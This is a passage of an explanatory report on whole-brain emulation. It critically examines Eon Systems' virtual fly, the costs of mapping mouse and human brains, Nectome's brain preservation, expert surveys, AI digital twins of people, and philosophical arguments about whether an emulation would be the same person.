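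Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* says the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The figure comes from a study of feeding and grooming, so it doesn't mean that 95% of a fly has been simulated. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model couldn't fly, learn, court a mate or sing.

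Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took another approach to modelling the fly's visual system. They fixed their network's wiring according to the map, then trained the neurons' unknown properties until the network could detect motion. Its predictions matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments. Training can therefore fill in some of what the map leaves out, at least where researchers know what a circuit is for.

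A newer map adds the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It covers about 166,700 neurons of an adult male, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). In September 2026 people were posting videos of this "fly brain" playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault looked at the code behind several of them and found that most didn't show a brain turning what it senses into movement. The maker of one demonstration, which played the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it had learned a single song and couldn't play others.

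### Eon Systems' virtual fly

The boldest claim so far came in March 2026, when the San Francisco startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, cleaning its antennae and eating banana. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce multiple behaviours. A couple of days later, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

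Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly worked. The company combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, a virtual body that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly. When virtual dust lands on the antennae, the program switches on the matching touch neurons. In each cycle, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few of its output neurons, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds.

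| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and with how many synapses | The 2024 map |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Software's guess from the microscope images |
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | The same simple rule for every neuron |
| Which output neurons steer the body, and how strongly | Eon's staff, partly by arbitrary choice |
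| How the legs move | Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies |
| Vision | Lappalainen's model, with almost no effect on behaviour |

The brain model therefore outputs commands such as "forward", "turn" and "groom", and software with walking already built in carries them out. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord carry out these commands, and Eon's model includes none of them. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is a sensible way to build a demonstration, but a copy of a fly would also need the nerve cord.

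Preserving Hope makes the most damaging criticism, which is that a three-line program telling the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The map probably does affect which command Eon's fly gives, because Shiu's model had already linked sugar to feeding without a body. But the lifelike movement that impressed people isn't evidence that it does.

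To make this point, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. "There's so much BS out there," Brunton told The Transmitter for its article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

The experiment isn't a perfect match for Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to join its parts, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* objected that Brunton's team suggested a randomly connected network would have worked just as well but hadn't tried one. They also pointed out that worms crawl by making rhythmic waves, so their wiring may be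 useful for walking. A test with random wiring would also help settle the argument about Eon. Researchers could shuffle the connections in its brain model, leave everything else alone, and see whether the fly still grooms and feeds at the right moments.

Some of the criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Ken Hayworth, who spoke at Itskov's New York congress and has advised Eon, says his most important advice was not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, conceded to The Transmitter that the simulation wasn't a "full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

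Eon also plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, or by about March 2028, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and nobody has mapped its whole brain. The US National Institutes of Health hopes to have scanned about a thirtieth of one by 2028. Unless another group maps the whole brain much sooner, Eon will have to guess most of the wiring, as Blue Brain did.

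### From a mouse to a human

Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the British research charity Wellcome of what a complete map of a mouse brain would require. Imaging all 70 million neurons would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, cost $200–300 million and produce about 500 petabytes of data. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

Proofreading is the largest cost because a mouse neuron is much larger and more branched than a fly's. Schons says a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or about 1.4 million people working for a year. He puts today's cost at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion in total. Wellcome's range works out at only $100–300 per neuron, so Wellcome had already assumed that the work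 would get cheaper.

There are two simple ways to scale the data up to a person. One is to multiply by the number of neurons, and the other is to multiply by the volume of the brain:

| Method | Mouse | Multiplied by | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons (70 million to 86 billion) | 500 petabytes | about 1,230 | about 600 exabytes |
| Volume (about 0.5 to 1,400 cubic centimetres) | 500 petabytes | about 2,800 | about 1,400 exabytes |

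An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, or a million one-terabyte drives. Brain volume predicts the amount of data better than the number of neurons does, because a microscope has to photograph all the tissue, including the wiring and supporting cells between neurons. A human brain has fewer neurons per cubic millimetre than a mouse's, so scaling up from a mouse brain by neuron count gives less than half the right answer.

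Zanichelli and colleagues give higher figures, about 1 exabyte for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human one. The difference is probably due to file format. A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes 10 nanometres wide. Storing one byte per cube takes 500 petabytes, which is Wellcome's figure, and storing two takes 1 exabyte. The best compression methods shrink such images by up to 128 times, which would reduce 2,800 exabytes to about 22.

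Cost is a bigger obstacle than storage, and it rules out mapping a human brain with the methods Wellcome priced in 2023. Scaled by volume to a human brain, Wellcome's imaging budget comes to $560–840 billion, for 56,000 microscopes running for five years. Its proofreading budget, scaled by the number of neurons, comes to roughly $9–26 trillion.

Running the model looks less demanding. Schons estimates that the simplest model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, and one of a human brain about 20,000. Large data centres already have that many, though the GPUs would spend much of their time waiting for data from each other.

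### A mouse map for $100 million

Schons, a doctor who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, found the idea of emulating a brain absurd when he read Wellcome's figures. He now thinks there is a way to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on a new way to image the brain and two new ways to trace its neurons.

Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with a light microscope, which is much faster and cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the one in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue evenly. Light microscopes normally can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue becomes 20 times as wide, a 10-nanometre detail grows to 200 and becomes visible. Dyes can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which is a clue to how it behaves.

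The non-profit E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart by getting each one to produce its own combination of proteins, which shows up under the microscope as a distinct colour. If a thin branch seems to end in one image and continue in another, software can compare the colours to check whether both pieces belong to the same neuron. So far this is a proof of concept, and it would have to work reliably in tens of millions of neurons.

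PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces proofreading about 80-fold. It was trained on the shapes of thousands of corrected neurons, so it can reject a join that would give a neuron an implausible shape.

These advances make Wellcome's estimate look out of date, but they don't quite bring the cost down to $100 million. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading budget by 80 still leaves about $90–260 million. At PATHFINDER's speed of 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If each hour requires a proofreader paid $25, that comes to about $190 million, excluding imaging. To meet Schons's budget, E11's colours would have to remove most of the remaining work. Later in the same essay, Schons says that a first mouse map would cost "in the low hundreds of millions", even if software does nearly all the proofreading.

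Still, a government or a rich donor could afford a few hundred million dollars, but probably not $21 billion. The bigger doubt is about scale, because the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and people are still proofreading it.

### Centuries or a few decades

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued in the *New York Times* in 2015 that uploading is extremely far away. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* summarises him as saying that it could take centuries, but in the excerpts it prints, "centuries" is his "wild guess" for mapping the connections of a whole human brain. He said recreating a particular person's mind might take thousands or even millions of years.

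Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer within "the next few decades". His optimistic date is the late 2040s, though he says it could slip by 20 to 50 years. He is also predicting something much easier than Miller was, because the first human emulation would combine data from many brains and would not reproduce any particular person. He regards copying an individual as more speculative still.

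They disagree most directly about imaging and tracing, where the evidence since 2015 favours Schons. When Miller wrote, the worm was the only adult animal with a complete map. Researchers have since mapped the fly, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for small animals today.

Even so, the past trend is too slow for Schons's date in the 2040s. The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 in 40 years, halving about every five and a half years. Schons suggests that a first human map might cost $100 billion, or just over $1 per neuron, compared with $1,000 for proofreading a mouse neuron now. Reaching that cost would take about ten more halvings, or more than 50 years at the old pace. However, PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving would equal more than six halvings, so costs may well fall faster than before. Schons budgets only tens of billions of dollars for the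 complete emulation, less than he allows for the map.

The harder disagreement is over inferring how each connection behaves. Miller thought neuroscience was enormously far from understanding how the brain works, and a cheaper map doesn't change that. Schons accepts that nobody will soon be able to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. He hopes researchers will learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and proteins, all of which they can measure in dead tissue. His date for a human emulation depends on this approach working, though he calls it speculative and says surprisingly few people are working on it.

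AI might speed up this work, but Schons doubts that it will shorten the timetable dramatically. Researchers still have to prepare tissue and record from living animals, and AI can't reduce the time a chemical needs to soak through a brain.

A young zebrafish may provide the first good test of his idea. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it responded to moving images and other stimuli, then scanned its brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the finished map in 2026. A team could then build a model from the map alone and compare its predictions with the recordings. Accurate predictions would give some reason to think the method could work in a mouse. If the predictions were poor, researchers with a complete map of a human brain would still not know how to simulate the brain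 from it, as has been true of the worm since 1986.

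## Preserved brains and digital twins as ways to store a person

Schons's optimistic date for running a human brain on a computer is the late 2040s, and many people alive today will die before then. The American company Nectome offers to preserve a customer's brain until somebody can read it. Others instead build a digital twin from what a person wrote and said. People already pay for brain preservation and talk to digital twins, but nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved brain, and a twin has no access to anything its subject never recorded.

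### Nectome's launch and the break with MIT

Nectome introduced itself to the public in March 2018 with a website that read, "What if we told you we could back up your mind?" According to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*, the company planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine under general anaesthetic and pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of their necks. The phrase "100 percent fatal" came from co-founder Aurelia Song, who appears under an earlier name in coverage from the time.

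The service wasn't on sale, but 25 people had each paid a refundable $10,000 to join a waiting list. One was Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, who said he was pretty sure minds would be digitised in his lifetime. Pattie Maes had noticed her colleagues setting the same deadline. Altman also helped run Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had put $120,000 into Nectome, so his deposit is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the idea.

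MIT was involved through Ed Boyden, who spoke at Itskov's New York congress. His laboratory was receiving about a third of a $960,000 federal grant to Nectome, to combine the company's chemistry with expansion microscopy. Within weeks MIT said it would end the arrangement. The MIT Media Lab explained that nobody knows which molecules a method must preserve to keep a person's memories, or whether someone's consciousness can be recreated. Nectome therefore couldn't have known in 2018 that its method worked, although this doesn't show that the method fails.

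Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute said Nectome rested on "a proposition that is just false" and feared that people might kill themselves to donate their brains, according to the BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT*. By 3 April Nectome had removed the wording about backing up minds from its website, and Song told Live Science that the company had no plans to use embalming fluid on a living person.

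### How the chemicals preserve a brain

Ordinary cryonics fills the brain with cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, and then cools it. The cryoprotectant pulls water out of the tissue and shrivels it, so that it becomes difficult or impossible to trace a synapse back to the neurons it joins. Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published a way round this in 2015, called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation:

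1. Pumps wash the blood out of the brain's vessels.
2. They replace it with glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, which ties neighbouring proteins together and stops decay almost at once. Biologists call this fixation.
3. Over several hours, the pumps add cryoprotectant. The tissue is no longer decaying, so they can do it slowly enough to avoid shrivelling it.
4. The brain cools to about −135°C and turns to a glassy solid without forming ice.

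The method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes for a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. Ken Hayworth, who founded the organisation, watched Song work for three days, put tamper-proof seals on the samples and took the microscope images himself. According to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, the rules required the connectome of the whole brain to survive. Nobody can image a whole pig's brain in enough detail to check this, so the judges traced neurons through randomly chosen samples.

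*Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund* (Song, 2026) describes the result as "every synapse intact". Random samples are good for finding widespread damage, but they can't support a claim about every synapse.

Cryonics customers generally hope that doctors will one day thaw and repair them. Fixation cross-links the brain's proteins, so a fixed brain can't simply restart. Nectome's customers therefore mostly depend on someone scanning and emulating the brain, or on a repair method that nobody has invented.

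### Twelve minutes after death

The prize-winning procedure began while the animal's heart was still beating, which no country's law allows for a person. Once the heart stops, the smallest blood vessels swell and clot, and the chemicals can no longer reach much of the brain. Song originally thought she would have about two hours, but her experiments on rats showed that she had twelve minutes with a blood thinner.

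The shorter window undermines Nectome's early results with people. In February 2018 the team preserved an elderly woman's brain two and a half hours after her death, and Song called it one of the best-preserved ever. She has since preserved a 46-year-old man's brain 90 minutes after he died. She considers it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but Hayworth doesn't think anyone could trace its connections. Song now says the same of every human brain she preserved after an appreciable delay. She deserves credit for publishing this, but it means the only evidence that the method works comes from animals.

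In its newest experiments, Nectome waited for the animal to die before preserving its brain. Song finished the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes, and she says the samples "appear traceable". The results are in a preprint that hadn't been peer reviewed when Future Timeline (2026) described it. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched the team preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. He picked slices with a random number generator, took them to a laboratory in Berkeley for imaging, and consulted several neuroscientists. He concluded that the connections were traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment. Critch's check is much better evidence than the company's own word, but it covered only eight slices from one rat.

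Nectome charges $250,000 for a preservation. Until the end of April 2026, it offered one for $100,000, or a $20,000 card that gives a discount which grows every year until the preservation is free after ten years. *Nectome all that I know*, an essay by someone who visited the company that March and bought two of the cards, explains the procedure. The customer travels to Oregon, where two doctors must agree that the customer has less than six months to live. The customer then drinks a lethal medicine in the living room of a converted house. Perhaps 50 minutes later, a nurse declares death and the team starts surgery in the next room. The body is then stored at about −30°C, which is cold enough because the fixed tissue hardly decays.

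At the time of the visit, Nectome had never performed the procedure on a customer. Its pigs were young and healthy and hadn't died slowly from a swallowed drug, which could damage the brain even before death. The visitor thinks Nectome is probably the best option available, but estimated a 75% chance that it will lose significant parts of many early customers' brains.

Storage also depends on an organisation that can keep the freezers running. The visitor believed that Nectome was spending at least $1 million a year and had begun 2026 with about $750,000. The company intends to hand the bodies to a separate non-profit with an endowment of roughly 100 times the yearly cost of storage. This would last indefinitely if the endowment earned 1% a year above inflation and the non-profit survived.

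### Can a brain that has stopped still hold a memory?

Fixation keeps the shapes of neurons, their connections, and most of the proteins, fats and genetic material in place. It ends all electrical activity and removes the differences in charge across the cells' membranes. Whether a person's memories survive depends on which of these things store them.

Heart surgery provides the best evidence that long-term memories don't need continuous brain activity. For some operations, surgeons cool the patient until the heart and the brain's electrical activity stop, sometimes for half an hour, and patients wake up with their memories and personalities. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, argue from such cases that lasting structures in the brain hold this information. They think short-term memories are more likely to be lost, so a revived customer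 might not remember their last conversation before preservation.

But the surgical patient's brain restarts with all its original parts, including any that scientists don't know about, whereas an emulation would have only the parts that somebody had measured and understood. So the operation shows that memories can survive the brain being stopped for half an hour, not that anyone could read them.

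Experiments on worms leave the same gap, because the worms were revived and nobody had to interpret their neurons. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports that worms that had learned a response still showed it after researchers froze and revived them. It adds that one of its own authors did the study and that nobody has independently replicated it.

Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called dendritic spines. In one experiment, spines on neurons from the hippocampus disappeared in the cold and returned to the same places when the tissue warmed up. A map made while they were missing would presumably have left out connections that the living tissue could restore.

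### What 312 neuroscientists thought

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists about this in late 2024. They invited people who had published on the physical traces of memory and people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. They emailed about 4,100 working addresses; 312 people replied and 230 finished the survey.

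About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. Only 46% agreed that a perfect snapshot of a whole brain, down to its molecules, would in principle be enough to read out one specific memory, such as a password, while 32% disagreed. Many of those who agreed that memories lie in the connections evidently thought that reading them would require more. When asked what else might be necessary, respondents most often chose a recording of the brain's changing activity.

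The survey then assumed that a laboratory had preserved a brain successfully with Song and Fahy's original method:

| Claim about the preserved brain | Median probability |
|---|---|
| It holds enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, in theory | 41% |
| An emulation based on it could reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
| The same, with recordings made while that animal was alive | 62% |

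The 41% figure is a poor summary of what people believed, because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Neuroscientists seem divided between those who think it would probably work and those who think it almost certainly wouldn't. The median answer was 30% among the memory specialists and 50% in the conference group, but with only 33 specialists, the difference could be due to chance.

The respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist:

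| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Kurzweil expects uploading in the early 2040s and Musk expects it by 2045, but the typical respondent's answers imply less than a 10% chance of it happening by then. The year 2125 is approximate, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. If it is about right, a Nectome customer who dies in 2027 would have to be stored for almost a century.

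Fewer than 8% of the people invited answered the survey, so it could easily be unrepresentative. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which made it less likely to attract enthusiasts for uploading, and it offered $20 or $75 for finishing. The researchers aren't neutral, though. Emil Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preservation, and Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Their published questions look reasonably fair, but the phrase "successfully preserved" excludes the problems that Nectome has had with every human brain so far. If preservation went well for three customers in four, the 40% would fall to 30%.

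### What 334 doctors thought

The same team surveyed American doctors in October 2025. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), the median doctor gave a 25.5% probability that preservation could keep enough information for a future revival.

The question behind that figure described an elderly patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that the brain was intact down to its synapses and key molecules. The doctors estimated the chance that "a significant amount" of the information needed for memory and personality was still there, so that reviving the patient "may be technologically possible", even in the distant future. An answer of 25% was therefore an estimate of whether that information had survived in an ideal case, not a prediction that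 a quarter of preserved people will wake up. When asked a simpler question without the ideal scenario, about 28% called it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% called it implausible.

The 334 doctors came from Sermo, an online network that pays its members to take surveys. Their invitation, unlike the neuroscientists', named the topic, "preservation procedures post declaration of death", so people who found the idea interesting may have been more likely to accept. The researchers excluded 41 people who finished the 15-minute survey in under three minutes. Most doctors have no special knowledge of how brains store memories, so their answers are better evidence of how they would respond to a patient's request. For example, 71% said they would allow a dying patient to have a blood thinner purely to improve the preservation.

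Both the paper and the press made the results sound stronger than they were. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5% with the 22% of people who survive to reach hospital after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest. The paper mentions only in brackets that the 22% is an observed survival rate, while the 25.5% is a guess about something that has never happened. The paper also describes the neuroscientists' 40% as the chance of preserving "an individual's brain" well enough for revival, although the original question was about an animal. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* gave neurosurgeons a median of 72%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper, where the medians for all specialties lay between about 20% and 30%.

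### Mindfiles, a father and RAI

Martine Rothblatt, who founded a satellite radio company and a biotechnology firm, proposes to store people without preserving their brains. A person would build up a "mindfile" of letters, photographs, videos and answers to questions about their attitudes. She argued in her 2014 book *Virtually Human* that future software would turn this file into a conscious "mindclone". *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) lists mindclones as "Available in unconscious formats", meaning that the chatbots exist but the conscious software doesn't.

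Her best-known demonstration is Bina48, a talking robot head modelled on her wife, Bina. David Hanson, who also made the android head that Itskov kept backstage, built Bina48 in 2010 using long interviews with Bina. When Amy Harmon of the *New York Times* interviewed the robot that year, many of its replies had little to do with her questions.

Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his father, Fredric, a conductor and composer who died in 1970. Ray's daughter Amy, who helped transcribe the letters, lectures and notes Fredric left behind, describes the chatbot in her 2023 graphic memoir, *Artificial*. The program converts the question and every stored sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then replies with the sentence whose numbers are closest to the question's. Every reply is therefore a sentence Fredric wrote, though perhaps about another subject.

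Newer twins pass the passages they find to a language model, with instructions to answer in the person's style. This makes the conversation much smoother but the answers less trustworthy. Suppose someone asks a twin what its subject ate on his seventh birthday, which he never wrote about. An older program might return an irrelevant sentence about food, and the user would notice. A language model, trained on thousands of childhood memoirs, can invent a story about his grandmother's plum cake that would sound like a real memory even to his children.

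In July 2026 Kurzweil presented a digital twin of himself, called RAI, at a United Nations summit in Geneva. Kurzweil Technologies' *Human-First Digital Twin Makes Its Debut on Center Stage* (2026) says RAI draws on his lifetime of knowledge and preserves "not simply what Ray Kurzweil knows, but how he thinks". The announcement reports no test of this. It quotes RAI calling itself "a continuation of the conversation", but a language model given that role would say something similar even if it had captured nothing about him.

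Kurzweil is also unusually easy to imitate, because he has published books and given interviews for decades, and any large language model was probably trained on many of them. A fair test would be to ask Kurzweil new questions in private, then compare his answers with RAI's and with those of an ordinary chatbot told to answer as him. If RAI's answers were no closer to his than the chatbot's, its makers would have added little to what was already public.

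### How well an interview predicts a person

Researchers have tested other people's digital twins in roughly this way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. For each question, experts on Dennett tried to pick his answer from a set of five, in which the other four came from the model. They were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so even experts often mistook the model's answers for Dennett's, although it had none of his private memories.

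Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans in 2024. An AI interviewed each person for two hours about their life and opinions, and a language model then used the transcript to predict their answers to a long social survey. It got about 69% right. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The widely quoted result that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves comes from dividing 69 by 81.

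Models given only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so much of that accuracy didn't come from knowing the individual. The two-hour interview added 14 points, which is useful to a pollster but captures only a small part of what makes someone a particular person. In games where participants divided or risked money, the interviews gave no clear advantage.

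Researchers at Columbia University led a larger set of tests in 2025, with less favorable results. Across 19 studies, twins based on people's answers to hundreds of questions were about 75% accurate, no better than models given only demographic facts. The correlation between a twin's answers and its subject's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often agree. If most people choose 4 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 4 will usually be close, but it can't identify who would choose 2.

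All these studies test how well a twin predicts what someone would say, which a husband or wife can often do too. A wife can know how her husband will vote without having a copy of his mind. Better predictions would make a twin more useful, for instance to grandchildren who want to know what their grandfather would have thought of them, but they wouldn't show that the twin remembered his life or experienced anything.

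### A copy made while the original lives

An emulation that had someone's memories would raise the harder question of whether it was that person. Suppose a machine scans Ruth's brain on Monday without harming her. On Tuesday, while Ruth has breakfast at home, a computer starts a perfect, conscious emulation of her that remembers her whole life up to the scan. The emulation believes that it is Ruth and asks to speak to her husband.

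The emulation and the woman at breakfast can't both be Ruth in the strict sense. If each were the same person as Monday's Ruth, they would be the same person as each other, but only the woman is eating breakfast. Most people would say that the woman is Ruth. If her doctor told her on Wednesday that she was dying, it probably wouldn't comfort her much to hear that the emulation was well.

Suppose the scan had destroyed Ruth's brain, as a scan of a Nectome customer's brain would. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the pessimistic argument. The emulation wasn't Ruth when she survived the scan, and whether she survives shouldn't affect who the emulation is. So it isn't Ruth when the scan kills her either. By the same reasoning, the Nectome customer has died, and the emulation is someone else with the customer's memories.

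Chalmers also gives an argument for survival, in which surgeons replace Ruth's brain gradually. Each month they swap 1% of it for an electronic part that does exactly the same job, and she goes on working and seeing her friends. Call the person after n months Rₙ. If replacing 1% never turns someone into a different person, then:

R₀ = R₁ = R₂ = … = R₁₀₀

After 100 months Ruth's brain is entirely electronic, and she is still Ruth. Anyone who disagrees has to say in which month she stopped existing, even though neither she nor her husband noticed a change.

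A critic can reply that survival might be lost gradually, as a heap of sand disappears grain by grain without any one grain making the difference. The argument may also justify faster procedures than cautious people would accept. If Ruth survives 100 months of replacement, it is hard to see why she wouldn't survive 100 hours or 100 seconds of it, and replacement that fast is very like a destructive scan. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, Itskov's former science director, argue along these lines that copying a brain preserves identity just as well as replacing it slowly. Chalmers is fairly confident about gradual replacement and much less sure about the fast, destructive kind. Gradual replacement requires a working brain, so his confidence in it doesn't extend to Nectome's customers, whose brains will have stopped working long before anyone makes an electronic part.

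Others think it hardly matters whether the emulation is strictly Ruth. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what we should care about in survival is that our memories, character and plans continue, and that they could continue in two people at once. On this view, dying after being copied well is about as good as ordinary survival. Song took a more practical version of this view in 2018, saying that to her a simulation was "close enough that it's worth something". Rothblatt goes further and regards a person and their mindclone as one identity in two places. That position becomes awkward within a week, when Ruth and the emulation have different memories and may both claim her house.

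The philosopher Eric Olson takes the opposing view that a person is a living human animal, so a computer program can't be a person however much it remembers. Chalmers and David Bourget surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, and about 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, while 27% thought the person would survive.

The answer matters more to some customers than to others. If Ruth wants her grandchildren to be able to talk to someone who remembers her life, an accurate emulation would be enough, even if it isn't her. If she is paying $250,000 because she wants to wake up, she also needs the emulation to be her.
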